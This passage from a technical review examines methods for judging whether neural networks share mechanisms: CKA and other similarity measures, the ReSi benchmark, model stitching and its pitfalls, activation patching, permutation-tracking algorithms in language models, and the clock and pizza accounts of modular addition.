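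The theorems don't justify inferring mechanism directly from CKA. Even when all units match, CKA can be low because one network has more copies of a unit or a larger scale, as with the nine copies of the shape unit. Yamins and Nayebi therefore propose removing such task-irrelevant differences before comparing geometry. The theorems also match units only on the task's inputs. On the toy task's training images, a colour unit and a shape unit have the same activations, so they would count as a match.

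Theiss and colleagues dispute the claim that difficulty alone makes networks converge. Developers often increase model size along with task difficulty, and larger models can add or duplicate more units, so the set of possible representations may not shrink. In their view, alignment also requires a constraint on the implementation, such as minimum norm.

Yamins and Nayebi accept this point for CKA and RSA, and they cite Theiss and colleagues in their analysis of those measures. The remaining disagreement is about how close real networks are to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that a network can have many redundant weights and still use most of the units in a layer, and that continued gains from larger language models suggest that the extra capacity is useful. They say researchers should measure directly how close a network is to minimal, for example by removing units or narrowing layers until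 performance falls. Until someone does this for the networks in a curriculum study, the theorems are weak grounds for assuming that those networks share a mechanism.

### Similar representations and similar functions

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. Braun and colleagues conclude that two networks can have the same representation and different functions. These results seem to conflict mostly because the two groups use different definitions.

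Usable information is how much a given class of predictors, such as linear ones, can reduce uncertainty about a target by using a representation. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if, once a predictor has either one, the other adds no usable information about the answer. Their basic definition of representational similarity applies the same condition to information about the input. Their practical version requires that each representation can be reconstructed from the other using an allowed class of maps. If the task's answer depends only on the input, equal information about the input implies equal information about the answer.

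| Pair of networks | Braun and colleagues | Almudévar and Ortega |
|---|---|---|
| Same hidden layer, but one output layer reads colour and the other reads shape | Same representation, different functions | Similar in both senses, because a new output layer could read either cue |
| Same outputs, hidden layers related by Q = diag(1, 3) | Different representations, same function | Similar in both senses if the allowed maps include all linear ones |
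| Same outputs, but one hidden layer also carries the object's size, which the task doesn't need | Different representations, same function | Functionally similar for the task, but not representationally similar |

Braun and colleagues define a network's function as the outputs it produces with its own output layer. Almudévar and Ortega consider what an ideal output layer could produce from the hidden activations. The first definition is usually the relevant one for a curriculum study, because a network that contains shape information but answers by colour differs from one that answers by shape.

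The two groups agree that networks can compute the same function without having similar representations. Almudévar and Ortega compared 58 image classifiers and often found high functional similarity between layers with low representational similarity. They counted functional similarity as high when joining one network's layer to the rest of another network gave more than 95% of the second network's accuracy.

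The guarantee applies only to perfect similarity. Networks X and Y from the previous section have a CKA of 0.994, and a similarity of 0.90 on Almudévar and Ortega's measure with all linear maps allowed. But Y has no shape unit, so a predictor that used Y's layer would reach only 50% accuracy on a task about shape, while one that used X's layer could reach 100%. In the experiments too, the probability of high functional similarity approached 1 only as representational similarity approached 1.

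For fully connected networks, CKA closely followed a measure of how well one layer can be reconstructed from another when the allowed maps were approximately rotations with uniform scaling (R² = 0.937). This supports using CKA to estimate reconstruction quality under such maps. However, CKA doesn't measure mechanism, because layers with the same information may have computed it in different ways.

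### Sensitivity and specificity in trained networks

Either inference can fail in theory, so it matters how often similarity measures give the right answer for trained networks. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) judges measures by whether they respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) but not to changes that don't (specificity).

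Their first specificity test compared BERT models pretrained with different seeds. Under a good measure, the seventh layers of two such models should be more similar than, say, the seventh and tenth layers of one model. CKA passed this test, but PWCCA failed because under PWCCA the two seventh layers were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in the same model.

For the sensitivity test, the researchers deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those of least variance, until the measured change exceeded the difference between networks trained from different seeds. They tracked the damage with a probe that classified the sentiment of film reviews. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and guessing would give 50%.

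They also tested whether differences in representation correlated with differences in accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs. They first used McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuned BERT models, whose accuracy on the HANS word-overlap pairs varied widely. They took the most accurate model as a reference and checked whether models with representations further from the reference model's also had lower accuracy. They repeated this with another 100 BERT models and a test of sentences with numbers.

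| Measure | Directions deleted before the change stood out | Probe accuracy by then | Rank correlation, HANS | Rank correlation, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% | 0.57 | 0.03 |

CKA did not detect a large loss of information because the deleted directions had low variance. PWCCA detected the loss earlier but was too sensitive to the random seed. Procrustes distance was a reasonable compromise between the two.

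The HANS result is encouraging because the measures detected part of a difference in generalization using only representations of ordinary sentences like those in training. But none did well on the sentences with numbers or on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less on these tests, which would make the differences harder to detect. A normal similarity score is therefore poor evidence that a curriculum network will generalize like its baseline.

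Braun and colleagues cite *System identification of neural systems* (Han and colleagues, 2023) for the point that representations can be hard to match even between networks that are identical except for their starting weights. If a measure gives such pairs low scores, a low score for a curriculum run is weak evidence that it learned a different mechanism.

### The ReSi benchmark

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures for images, language and graphs (networks of linked items). One of their six tests resembles the problem of detecting a change of mechanism. For this test, they added artificial shortcuts to the training data and trained groups of five models. The shortcut always revealed the correct label in one group, was random in another, and was correct for a fixed share of the examples in the remaining groups. They then compared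 the models' last hidden layers on test inputs where the shortcut was random and so didn't predict the label.

A good measure should give higher scores to pairs from the same group than to pairs from different groups. The area under the precision-recall curve quantifies this. All pairs are sorted by similarity, and a threshold moves down the list. At each threshold, precision is the share of pairs above it that come from the same group, and recall is the share of all same-group pairs that are above it. The area is 1 if every same-group pair scores higher than every mixed pair. A random ordering scores roughly the share of all pairs that are same-group, which is 0.29 for three groups of five and 0.17 for five groups of five.

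| Measure | GraphSAGE on Flickr | BERT on SST2 | ResNet18 on ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| PWCCA | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.99 |

CKA separated the groups perfectly for the image models on ImageNet100, which contains 100 of ImageNet's classes, and for GraphSAGE, a network for graph data, on the Flickr graph data set. It did poorly for BERT on SST2, a set of film-review sentences. The BERT models were fine-tuned from versions with different pretraining seeds, and the differences between those seeds may have hidden the effect of the shortcut.

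No measure performed best in every domain. Across all tests combined, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. It ranked first for language even though it scored 0.38 on the shortcut test. Researchers who want to detect shortcuts should therefore choose a measure by its results on that test with a similar model, and preferably repeat the test on their own architecture.

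### Groups are easier to separate than one pair

Even an area of 1.00 in the shortcut test doesn't mean that CKA can classify a single pair of networks. Suppose same-group pairs have CKA scores between 0.90 and 0.95, and mixed pairs between 0.80 and 0.88. The area is 1.00 because the ranges don't overlap, but a researcher with only one pair, at 0.87, can't tell that this is low for the architecture, layer and inputs. In another architecture, two baseline seeds might score 0.60.

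The researchers also chose how the groups would differ and made the difference large, whereas a curriculum may have a much smaller effect. And the models are grouped by how they were trained, which may not match what each one learned. If half the seeds in every group learned to use shape and half colour, as can happen when training is unstable, a similarity measure could separate the two mechanisms perfectly and still score badly. Klabunde and colleagues checked that their models' validation performance fitted the intended behaviour, but they note that models with the same behaviour could still differ internally.

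A curriculum study can use the same group design. Five curriculum runs and five baseline runs at matched loss give 45 pairs, 20 of them within a group. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and at most one of them can perfectly separate the within-group pairs from the between-group pairs. If the order of the data had no effect, the probability of a perfect separation would therefore be at most 0.8%.

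A perfect separation would show that the curriculum changed the representation, but the change could still be only in scale or speed. None of ReSi's six tests uses groups that differ only in training time. A researcher can add such a group by taking checkpoints from five more baseline runs at a loss that is higher by the error in the loss matching. If CKA separates these checkpoints from the original baseline runs as clearly as it separates the curriculum runs, a small difference in training progress could explain the curriculum result.

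## Stitching one network's layers to another's

In stitching, a researcher joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained map, then checks whether the joined network still does the task. The map allows for differences such as the scale of a feature. CKA can be low for two networks that differ only in that scale, even though the next layer's weights can cancel the difference.

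### The procedure

Call the network that supplies the early layers the sender, A, and the one that supplies the late layers the receiver, B. The steps are:

1. Choose a layer at which to cut both networks, usually the same one in each.
2. Freeze A's layers up to the cut and B's layers after it.
3. Insert an affine map, the stitch, which multiplies A's activations by a matrix M and adds a vector b.
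4. Train only M and b, usually to predict the correct labels.
5. Compare the joined network's accuracy on new data with B's own accuracy.

The joined network is

J(x) = B_late( M · A_early(x) + b ),

and the stitching penalty is the accuracy lost by using J instead of B. In a convolutional network, the stitch applies the same M and b at every position in the image. In a transformer, it applies them to every token.

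The two networks related by Q = diag(1, 3) in the previous section have a CKA of 0.78, but a stitch with M = diag(1, 1/3) joins them without penalty. A stitch can also drop units that the receiver doesn't use.

### The inference from success

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) made it a general test of whether networks have similar representations. They argued that if two networks of the same architecture can be stitched together at every layer with a low penalty, their internal representations are essentially equivalent.

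In their experiments on CIFAR-10, stitching together networks trained with different seeds raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points. On ImageNet, stitching networks trained with labels to networks that had learned all but their last layer without labels raised it by at most about 5 points. The researchers took this as support for what they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

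A very flexible stitch could solve the task by itself. To rule this out, Bansal and colleagues also used an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so they concluded that the stitch was only aligning representations.

In one experiment relevant to training speed, they joined a network's early layers after 40, 80 and 160 passes through the data to its late layers from pass 80. Early layers from later checkpoints worked too, and longer training gave better results. Being further along in training therefore doesn't make a sender look incompatible. But a less advanced sender can have a penalty simply because it has learned less, so curriculum and baseline checkpoints still need to have the same loss.

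### Coloured digits

Two networks can be stitched together successfully even when they are known to use different cues. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained ResNet-18 classifiers on versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with coloured backgrounds. In the main version, each digit always had its own background colour, so a network could find the label from either the digit or the colour. In other versions, only one of these cues predicted the label, which forced the network to use it. One version had only patches of colour, with no digits.

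The receiver was a network trained on digits with random background colours, so it had to use shape. The researchers trained and tested the stitch on the main version, where both cues were available. These are the results for a cut before the first residual block (a group of layers with a shortcut connection around it), averaged over five initializations:

| What the sender learned from | Sender's own accuracy | Accuracy when joined to the digit network |
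|---|---|---|
| Digits with matching colours | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Digits with random colours | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Colours with random digits | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Patches of colour only | 68.6% | 99.9% |

On its own, the digit network scored 97.8%, so every sender passed the test. The colour networks also passed at the other four cut points. By the usual interpretation, a network that classifies by colour would have the same representations as one that classifies by shape.

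The colour networks might still have passed on some information about the digits without using it themselves. Smith and colleagues ruled this out by removing the digits from the data. They joined a receiver trained on ordinary greyscale digits, which scored 99.0% on its own task, to a sender trained on colour patches. They trained and tested the stitch on colour patches only. The joined network scored 100% at every cut point, although the sender had no information about digits to pass on.

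They then replaced the sender with random noise. For each of the ten classes they drew one random vector of activations and made thousands of examples by adding a little noise to it. The digit network also classified these activations through a stitch without loss. The same method worked on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, whose own accuracy was 76.1%. Accuracy on the noise was below 5% at the first two of six cut points, 96.6% at the third, and 100% at the later ones.

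### Separable classes are enough

Smith and colleagues think stitching works in these cases because the sender's activations form a separate cluster for each class. The stitch only has to move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the right label, regardless of what the sender used to form the clusters.

Geometry supports this explanation. An affine map can send ten cluster centres to any ten chosen points, provided that no centre is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. Random vectors with hundreds of entries almost always meet this condition. If the clusters are tight, their members also land close to the chosen points. A convolutional stitch has less freedom at early layers because it must use the same map at every position. This may be one reason the noise failed at the first two cut points in the ImageNet network.

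The researchers checked the explanation by raising the noise level from 0.5 to 1.0 to spread the noise clusters out. Accuracy in a greyscale digit network fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. The intact network's accuracy on digits is about 98%. They also stitched networks to themselves with shifted labels, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked well at later layers, even though the network must represent a 7 and an 8 differently to tell them apart.

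Untrained senders, which Bansal and colleagues had used as a control, also passed in some of these experiments. The control fails when random convolutions leave the classes easy to separate, as they do with colour patches. An untrained sender joined to a greyscale digit network classified the patches with 100% accuracy at every layer.

The choice of images matters as much for stitching as for CKA. On the toy task's training images, a network with only a colour unit stitches perfectly to one with only a shape unit. If the stitch's data also contain equally many red squares and blue circles, labelled by shape, the colour unit can't predict the label and accuracy falls to 50%. Adding such images helps, but a colour network's early layers may still carry shape information that the network never uses. A successful stitch would then show only that the information is available.

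Stitching can't tell the conjunction and veto networks' mechanisms apart, even with conflict images. Let h be the conjunction network's hidden unit, v the veto network's hidden unit, and s the veto network's shape signal. Setting s = h and v = 0 joins the conjunction network's hidden layer to the veto network's output, and setting h = s − v joins the veto network's hidden layer to the conjunction network's output. Both joined networks are right on all four kinds of image.

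### Three things to match

The stitch in these examples learns from the correct labels. Researchers also use two other targets:

| Objective | What the stitch minimizes | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Task labels | Cross-entropy between J(x) and the label | Solving the task in any way |
| Receiver's outputs | Cross-entropy between J(x) and B(x) | Giving the same answers as B, including its errors |
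| Direct matching | Distance between M · A_early(x) + b and B_early(x) | Reproducing B's activations at the cut |

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compared direct matching with training the stitch on the receiver's outputs. Direct matching uses least squares to find the best-fitting map in one step, without gradient descent. If the rows of matrices X and Y are the activations of A and B, the solution is M = X⁺Y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. Between networks with different seeds, stitches trained on the receiver's outputs nearly always gave good accuracy, while direct matching failed badly at several layers. Least squares gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance, which aren't necessarily those that the receiver's later layers depend on.

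Training the stitch for accuracy has the opposite problem, because the stitch can produce activations that the receiver never produces itself. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined every pair of 16 small ResNets at all combinations of blocks. A sender's layer could replace almost any earlier layer of the receiver, even a distant one, with high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch was "hacking" the receiver with unrealistic activations, but their test was inconclusive.

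Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the receiving network's normal activations from unusual ones. When the stitch was trained on task labels, the detector could usually separate the stitch's output from normal activations almost completely. This sometimes happened even when the stitch joined a layer to itself and training started from the identity map, which was already a perfect solution.

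They also tested whether each method gives a layer its highest similarity with itself, and with the corresponding layer in a network trained from another seed. The percentages are the share of layers identified correctly:

| Method | Itself, ResNet-18 | Other seed, ResNet-18 | Itself, ViT-Tiny | Other seed, ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on labels, accuracy | 64% | 35% | 24% | 10% |
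| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 66% | 100% | 12% |
| Direct matching, remaining distance | 100% | 93% | 100% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 96% | 100% | 35% |

No method did well between seeds on ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, given that guessing among its 12 blocks would score about 8%.

Direct matching measures both the accuracy of the joined network and the distance that remains between the activations, and the two can lead to different conclusions. When all four kinds of image are equally common, the conjunction network's h explains only 24% of the variance in the veto network's s and v. The remaining distance reveals this difference, even though the directly matched stitch gives the right output on every image.

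Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching as a compromise between comparing geometry and comparing function. But direct matching doesn't solve the problem of the coloured digits, because if both networks form tight clusters for the same classes, an affine map can send A's clusters onto B's, and the mapped activations will resemble the ones B normally produces.

### What a failed stitch can mean

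A high penalty may mean that no good stitch exists, or that training didn't find one. Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitches between the same two networks from 50 random starting points and 50 least-squares solutions. Some random starts got stuck at poor accuracy, while the least-squares starts did consistently well. The measured accuracy is therefore a lower bound on what the best stitch could achieve.

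Stitching can also fail for less interesting reasons than a difference in mechanism. Smith and colleagues stitched two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary ImageNet and one on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture doesn't predict the label. With the ordinary network as the sender, the joined network scored up to 74.3%, well above the receiver's 60.2%. In the other direction it reached only 49.2%, compared with the receiver's 76.1%. A difference in cues can't easily explain why only one direction failed. They suggest that the stylized network separates the classes less well on its own difficult images.

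The two groups disagree about how to interpret failures. Balogh and Jelasity think stitches trained on task labels succeed so easily that they are suitable for showing that two networks are not similar. Smith and colleagues think a failure is weak evidence, because a good linear map may still exist. Two controls can help narrow down the cause of a failure. Stitching the receiver to itself tests whether the training procedure can find a map that is known to exist, and stitching baseline seeds to each other measures the normal penalty. If the cut is just before the receiver's final linear layer, the cross-entropy loss is convex in M and b, so poor local minima can't explain the failure.

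### Training on images that the sender cannot tell apart

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) proposes a fix for misleading stitching successes. Two networks that use different cues also ignore different things. A network that relies on colour gives a red circle and a red square the same activations, while a network that relies on shape does not. Ordinary stitching does not test for this difference if the training images contain only red circles and blue squares.

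Their method changes the images used to train the stitch. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust it over 200 steps until the sender's activations at the cut are almost the same as for x. The resulting image, x′, satisfies

‖A_early(x′) − A_early(x)‖ / ‖A_early(x)‖ ≤ ρ

for a small tolerance ρ. They train the stitch on the new images, with the receiver's outputs or activations on x′ as the target, and then test the joined network on ordinary images.

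In the toy task, let the sender be the colour network and the receiver the shape network. An image x′ made from a red circle must be red, but it can have any shape. Suppose half of these images are circles and half are squares. The receiver then outputs 1 for half of the red images and 0 for the rest, and likewise for the blue ones. Colour no longer predicts the target, so the best the stitch can do is output 0.5 for everything, and the joined network fails on ordinary red circles too.

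The stitch's training target has to come from the receiver. With the original labels, x′ would have the same label as x and nearly the same activations in the sender, so using x′ would barely change the training.

Running the test in only one direction can also miss a difference. A sender that represents both colour and shape would pass with the shape network as receiver, because x′ would have to match x in both cues. Only swapping the roles could reveal that this sender's later layers depend on colour. Curriculum and baseline networks should therefore each serve as both sender and receiver.

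### Shortcuts and robust networks

Athanasiadis and colleagues measure success by how closely the joined network's probabilities match the receiver's on each image:

agreement = Σ p_J(o) · p_B(o) / max( Σ p_J(o)², Σ p_B(o)² ),

where the sums run over the possible labels o. For two labels with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in one network and 0.6 and 0.4 in the other, agreement is 0.58/0.82 = 0.71. Unlike CAPA, this measure gives every network an agreement of 1 with itself, however uncertain it is.

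In the first experiment, the receiver was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The senders were the receiver itself, networks trained with other seeds, networks that had learned their features without labels, and networks trained on images with a coloured pixel that revealed the class. The last group scored barely above chance on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so they clearly relied on the pixel. The researchers cut the networks at nine places and averaged the results over three initializations.

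With ordinary stitching, all four kinds of sender reached high agreement in the deep layers, whether the stitch learned from labels, outputs or activations. With the new images, agreement declined faster the more the sender's training differed from the receiver's, and for the shortcut networks it quickly dropped to chance. The method therefore separated a pair known to use different cues, which ordinary stitching could not do.

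The second experiment tested whether the stitch itself would learn to use the revealing pixels. The sender had learned ten ImageNet classes and the receiver the CIFAR-10 classes, and neither had been trained on images with those pixels. The researchers added the pixels only to the stitch's training data, then measured how much agreement fell when they swapped the pixels between classes. A large fall means that the stitch had learned to use the pixels. The fall was large for every objective in ordinary stitching, but much smaller and often close to zero with the new method.

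The third experiment concerned adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes chosen to make a network err. The researchers trained two ordinary (non-robust) networks and two robust ones, whose training data were half adversarial examples with changes of at most 8/255 per colour value. Ordinary stitching had suggested that robust and non-robust networks were similar on unaltered images, but the new method showed clear differences between them. Robust networks agreed with each other more than any other combination did.

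Two ordinary networks that differ only in their seed also ignore somewhat different things, so a curriculum study again needs to compare its results with the agreement between baseline seeds.

### Assumptions and open questions

The method assumes that a single best stitch exists for ordinary images, so that any drop in agreement must come from a difference in what the networks ignore. But several stitches can fit the training images equally well, and one learned from artificial images may work worse on ordinary ones for other reasons. The artificial images also match the originals only approximately. In a check on 100 ImageNet classes, Athanasiadis and colleagues found noticeable deviations starting in the early or middle layers.

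To combine the advantages of existing objectives, the researchers propose matching the receiver's activations at the cut and at every later layer up to the last hidden one. No objective was best for every architecture. For ViT-Tiny, direct matching best prevented the stitch from using the pixels. ViT-Base, a larger transformer, could not be stitched properly even to itself when the target was the receiver's outputs, so low agreement in that setting is not evidence that the mechanisms differ.

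All the experiments use image classifiers, and none compares checkpoints from different steps of one run. Networks may ignore more details as they train, so an early and a late checkpoint could fail the test even though they differ only in training time. The control suggested for CKA, which uses baseline checkpoints at a slightly higher loss, would also reveal this.

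## Probing and intervening on the internal computation

A successful stitch shows that the receiver can use the sender's activations, but not how either network computes its own answers. Researchers can study this computation more directly by reading quantities from a network's activations and by changing the activations to see whether the output changes.

### Probes and activation patching

Probes show that a layer contains some information but not that the network uses it. A linear probe extracts the information with a weighted sum of the layer's units.

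Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher chooses a clean input and a corrupted input that lead to different answers, and records the network's activations on the clean one. They then run the corrupted input but replace some of its activations with those from the clean run. If the output moves toward the clean answer, the network uses something in the replaced activations. Let LD be the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. Then

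restored share = (LD after patching − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

If LD is 4 for the clean input, −4 for the corrupted input and 2 after patching, the restored share is 6/8 = 0.75. Patching a unit that has no effect on the output would restore nothing.

Patching can also distinguish the conjunction and veto networks from the toy task, which give the same outputs on every image. Both output 1 for a red circle. Suppose a researcher replaces the hidden unit's activation on that image with its activation on a blue square, which is 0 in both networks. The conjunction network's output falls to 0 because it copies the hidden unit, but the veto network's output stays at 1 because its hidden unit was already 0. If the replacement activation came from a blue circle instead, both outputs would fall to 0, so the result depends on which inputs the researcher pairs.

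### Candidate algorithms for tracking permutations

A patching result is easy to explain after the fact, so it is better to write down candidate algorithms and derive what each predicts for every measurement before measuring. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) applied this method in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* to language models that track the order of three or five objects. The model reads a list of rearrangements, called permutations, and must give the resulting order after each one.

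Suppose three objects start in the order ABC. Swapping the first two gives BAC, moving the first object to the end gives ACB, swapping the last two gives ABC, and moving the first object to the end again gives BCA. A sequential algorithm computes these orders one after another.

An associative algorithm combines neighbouring actions before applying them to the objects. The first two actions together swap the last two objects, and the last two actions together swap the first and last objects. Combining these two results turns ABC into ACB and then BCA, which gives the same answer in two rounds instead of four. Seven rounds are enough for 100 actions because each round doubles the number of actions combined.

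A parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the final permutation is odd or even, then uses an associative procedure to choose among the orders with that parity. A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps and even otherwise. In the example, the two swaps are each odd, while moving the first object to the end takes two swaps and is even. Because the list has two odd actions, the result must be even, which leaves only ABC, BCA and CAB. The model can find the parity in a few layers, however long the list is, because it only has to count the odd actions.

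The researchers also considered a parallel algorithm that finds the whole answer in a fixed number of layers. Such an algorithm exists for three objects, but computer scientists believe none exists for five.

### What each algorithm predicts

For patching, Li and colleagues used pairs of sequences that differ only in the first action. They replaced the activations at the first few positions, called a prefix, in one layer. As computation proceeds, information about the first action moves to later positions, so the prefix has to be longer to restore the clean answer. For a list of eight actions, the algorithms predict these minimum lengths:

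| Layers completed | Sequential | Associative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |

In the parallel algorithm, the required prefix jumps to the full list after a fixed number of layers. The parity-associative prediction depends on whether the two sequences have the same final parity. If they do, the required prefix doubles with each layer, as in the associative algorithm. If they don't, patching a partial prefix can't restore the answer once the early layers have computed parity, because the last position already holds the wrong parity. Averaged over both types of pair, the results should show a middle region where patching restores about half of the clean answer.

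Probe results should also differ between the algorithms. With 100 actions, a probe for the order of the objects should succeed at about 3% of positions after three layers of the sequential algorithm and 8% after three layers of the associative one. After five layers, the figures are 5% and 32%. A probe for parity should succeed at every position from an early layer onward only if the network uses the parallel or parity-associative algorithm.

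### What the trained models did

In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on general text. For each number of objects, they generated one million sequences of 100 actions, trained on 90% of them for 20 passes, and kept the rest for analysis. They also ran experiments with GPT-2 models, other model sizes, models trained from random weights, and up to 12 random data orders.

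The patching results fell into two clusters, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative algorithm. The researchers found no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithm. The other measurements separated the same two groups:

| Measurement | Associative models | Parity-associative models |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix needed in patching | Grows exponentially with depth | Same growth if parities match; otherwise only partial restoration after the early layers |
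| Probe for the order | Accuracy rises roughly exponentially with depth | Same |
| Probe for parity | Fails at every layer, or succeeds only at the last | Succeeds from an early layer |
| Sequence length at which accuracy drops below 98% | Same for order and parity | Longer for parity than for order |
| Order of learning | Parity and order improve together | Parity at all 100 positions first, then order |

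The results for sequence length and order of learning add independent support. A model that computes parity separately can still get parity right on sequences too long for the rest of its computation, and can learn parity before the rest. The attention patterns are also consistent with a separate parity computation. In the parity-associative models, some early attention heads focused on odd actions at up to 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the associative models did so at more than 6%.

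Probing only the last layer for parity would have misclassified some of the associative models. Parity was linearly decodable from that layer, but patching indicated that these models compute parity together with the order rather than before it.

Li and colleagues stress that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient for the corresponding algorithms. A missing associative signature rules out the associative algorithm, but a model with the signature could be running something more complicated. The evidence that the two groups differ is therefore stronger than the evidence for the details of either algorithm.

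Even models in the same group differed at a finer level. In parity-associative models for three objects, the final activations formed a triangular prism, with parity along its length and a pair of orders on each of its three lengthwise edges. The pairings varied from model to model. If the description φ includes them, two models that both compute parity first can still count as having different mechanisms.

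### Data order and earlier training

Some runs differed only in the order of the training data, yet learned different mechanisms. Architecture and starting weights strongly affected how often each mechanism appeared, while model size made little difference. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the associative and parity-associative mechanisms, with or without pretraining. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism with pretraining and the parity-associative one without it.

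The researchers could also influence which algorithm a model learned. When they first trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to predict only the parity of each sequence, and then trained them on the full task, the models learned the parity-associative algorithm. This worked even for pretrained Pythia models, which usually learn the associative algorithm. As a control, they first trained models to predict random permutation symbols. This didn't change the proportion of models that learned each algorithm, so extra training on the same symbols was not enough to cause the shift.

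Another preliminary task had the opposite effect. Models started from random weights and trained to predict the next symbol in generated documents, where some permutation symbols tended to occur together, as related words do in texts on a topic. These models always became associative afterwards.

These preliminary tasks change what the model learns to predict, not just the order of the data. In the experiment closest to an ordinary curriculum, five GPT-2 models trained on the first 10 actions, then the first 25, the first 50 and finally all 100. Two became associative and three parity-associative, which is close to the usual split. Five models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If the curriculum had raised the true share of associative models to 70%, there would still be about a 16% chance of getting two or fewer in five.

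For these experiments on causes, the researchers classified models by how well they handled different sequence lengths after 10,000 training steps (less than two passes through the data), without waiting for the full patching and probing signatures. This early classification is plausible because the pattern of errors predicts the eventual mechanism, but it is less direct evidence than patching.

### A change of mechanism that also changes speed

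Associative models tended to converge faster and to a lower loss. If a curriculum made more runs associative, the average loss across runs would fall faster, and a researcher who looked only at the loss curves might conclude that the curriculum had merely accelerated training. A difference in training speed may therefore be the result of a difference in mechanism.

Comparing checkpoints at equal loss can expose this. For three objects, an idealized model that predicts only the parity, and does so correctly at all 100 positions, gives each of the three orders with that parity a probability of 1/3. Its loss is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. An idealized associative model that predicts the exact order at the first 39 positions and gives all six orders equal probability at the other 61 has nearly the same loss, 0.61 × ln 6 ≈ 1.09.

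| Idealized model | Loss | Parity accuracy | Accuracy on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity first | 1.10 | 100% | 33% |
| Associative | 1.09 | 70% | 49% |

Speeding up or slowing down the associative run would not give it perfect accuracy on parity and 33% on the order, because its parity accuracy improves only as it learns the order. The two runs therefore differ in more than speed, even though one is also faster. Real models won't have such sharp boundaries, but the training curves of Li and colleagues show the same contrast.

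### The clock and the pizza

The two permutation algorithms fail at different sequence lengths, which is a practical reason to treat them as different mechanisms. Researchers disagree, however, about whether two published accounts of modular addition describe different mechanisms. Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, such as 12 on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

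In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Many of the networks represented the 59 numbers as points on circles, with the number a at angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. Circles with different values of k can arrange the numbers in different orders.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points and combines the products, using identities such as

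cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)).

Its score for a candidate answer c is

Q_clock = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) ).

It lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the sum a + b determines the direction of that line. The network can identify the line with absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. The resulting score is

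Q_pizza = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

On a 12-hour dial with 30° per hour, 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°. The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. In the pizza algorithm, the midpoint of the two points lies in the direction of 15°, and doubling this also gives 30°. But the midpoint is only 0.26 of the radius from the centre, so the pizza score is about a quarter of the clock score. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, the midpoint is the centre itself, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8 using one circle. Networks get around this by using several circles with different values of k.

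The formulas lead to two tests. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the first number's point has the same effect on a score as the same change to the second's. It is the average cosine similarity of the two gradients,

average of sim( ∂Q/∂E_a, ∂Q/∂E_b ),

where E_a and E_b are the representations of the two numbers. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the points, so the gradients are equal. In the clock algorithm, each number's gradient depends on the other number, so they generally differ.

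Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's score depends on the difference a − b. It is the score's average standard deviation among pairs with the same difference, divided by its standard deviation among all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the score, as the extra factor in Q_pizza predicts.

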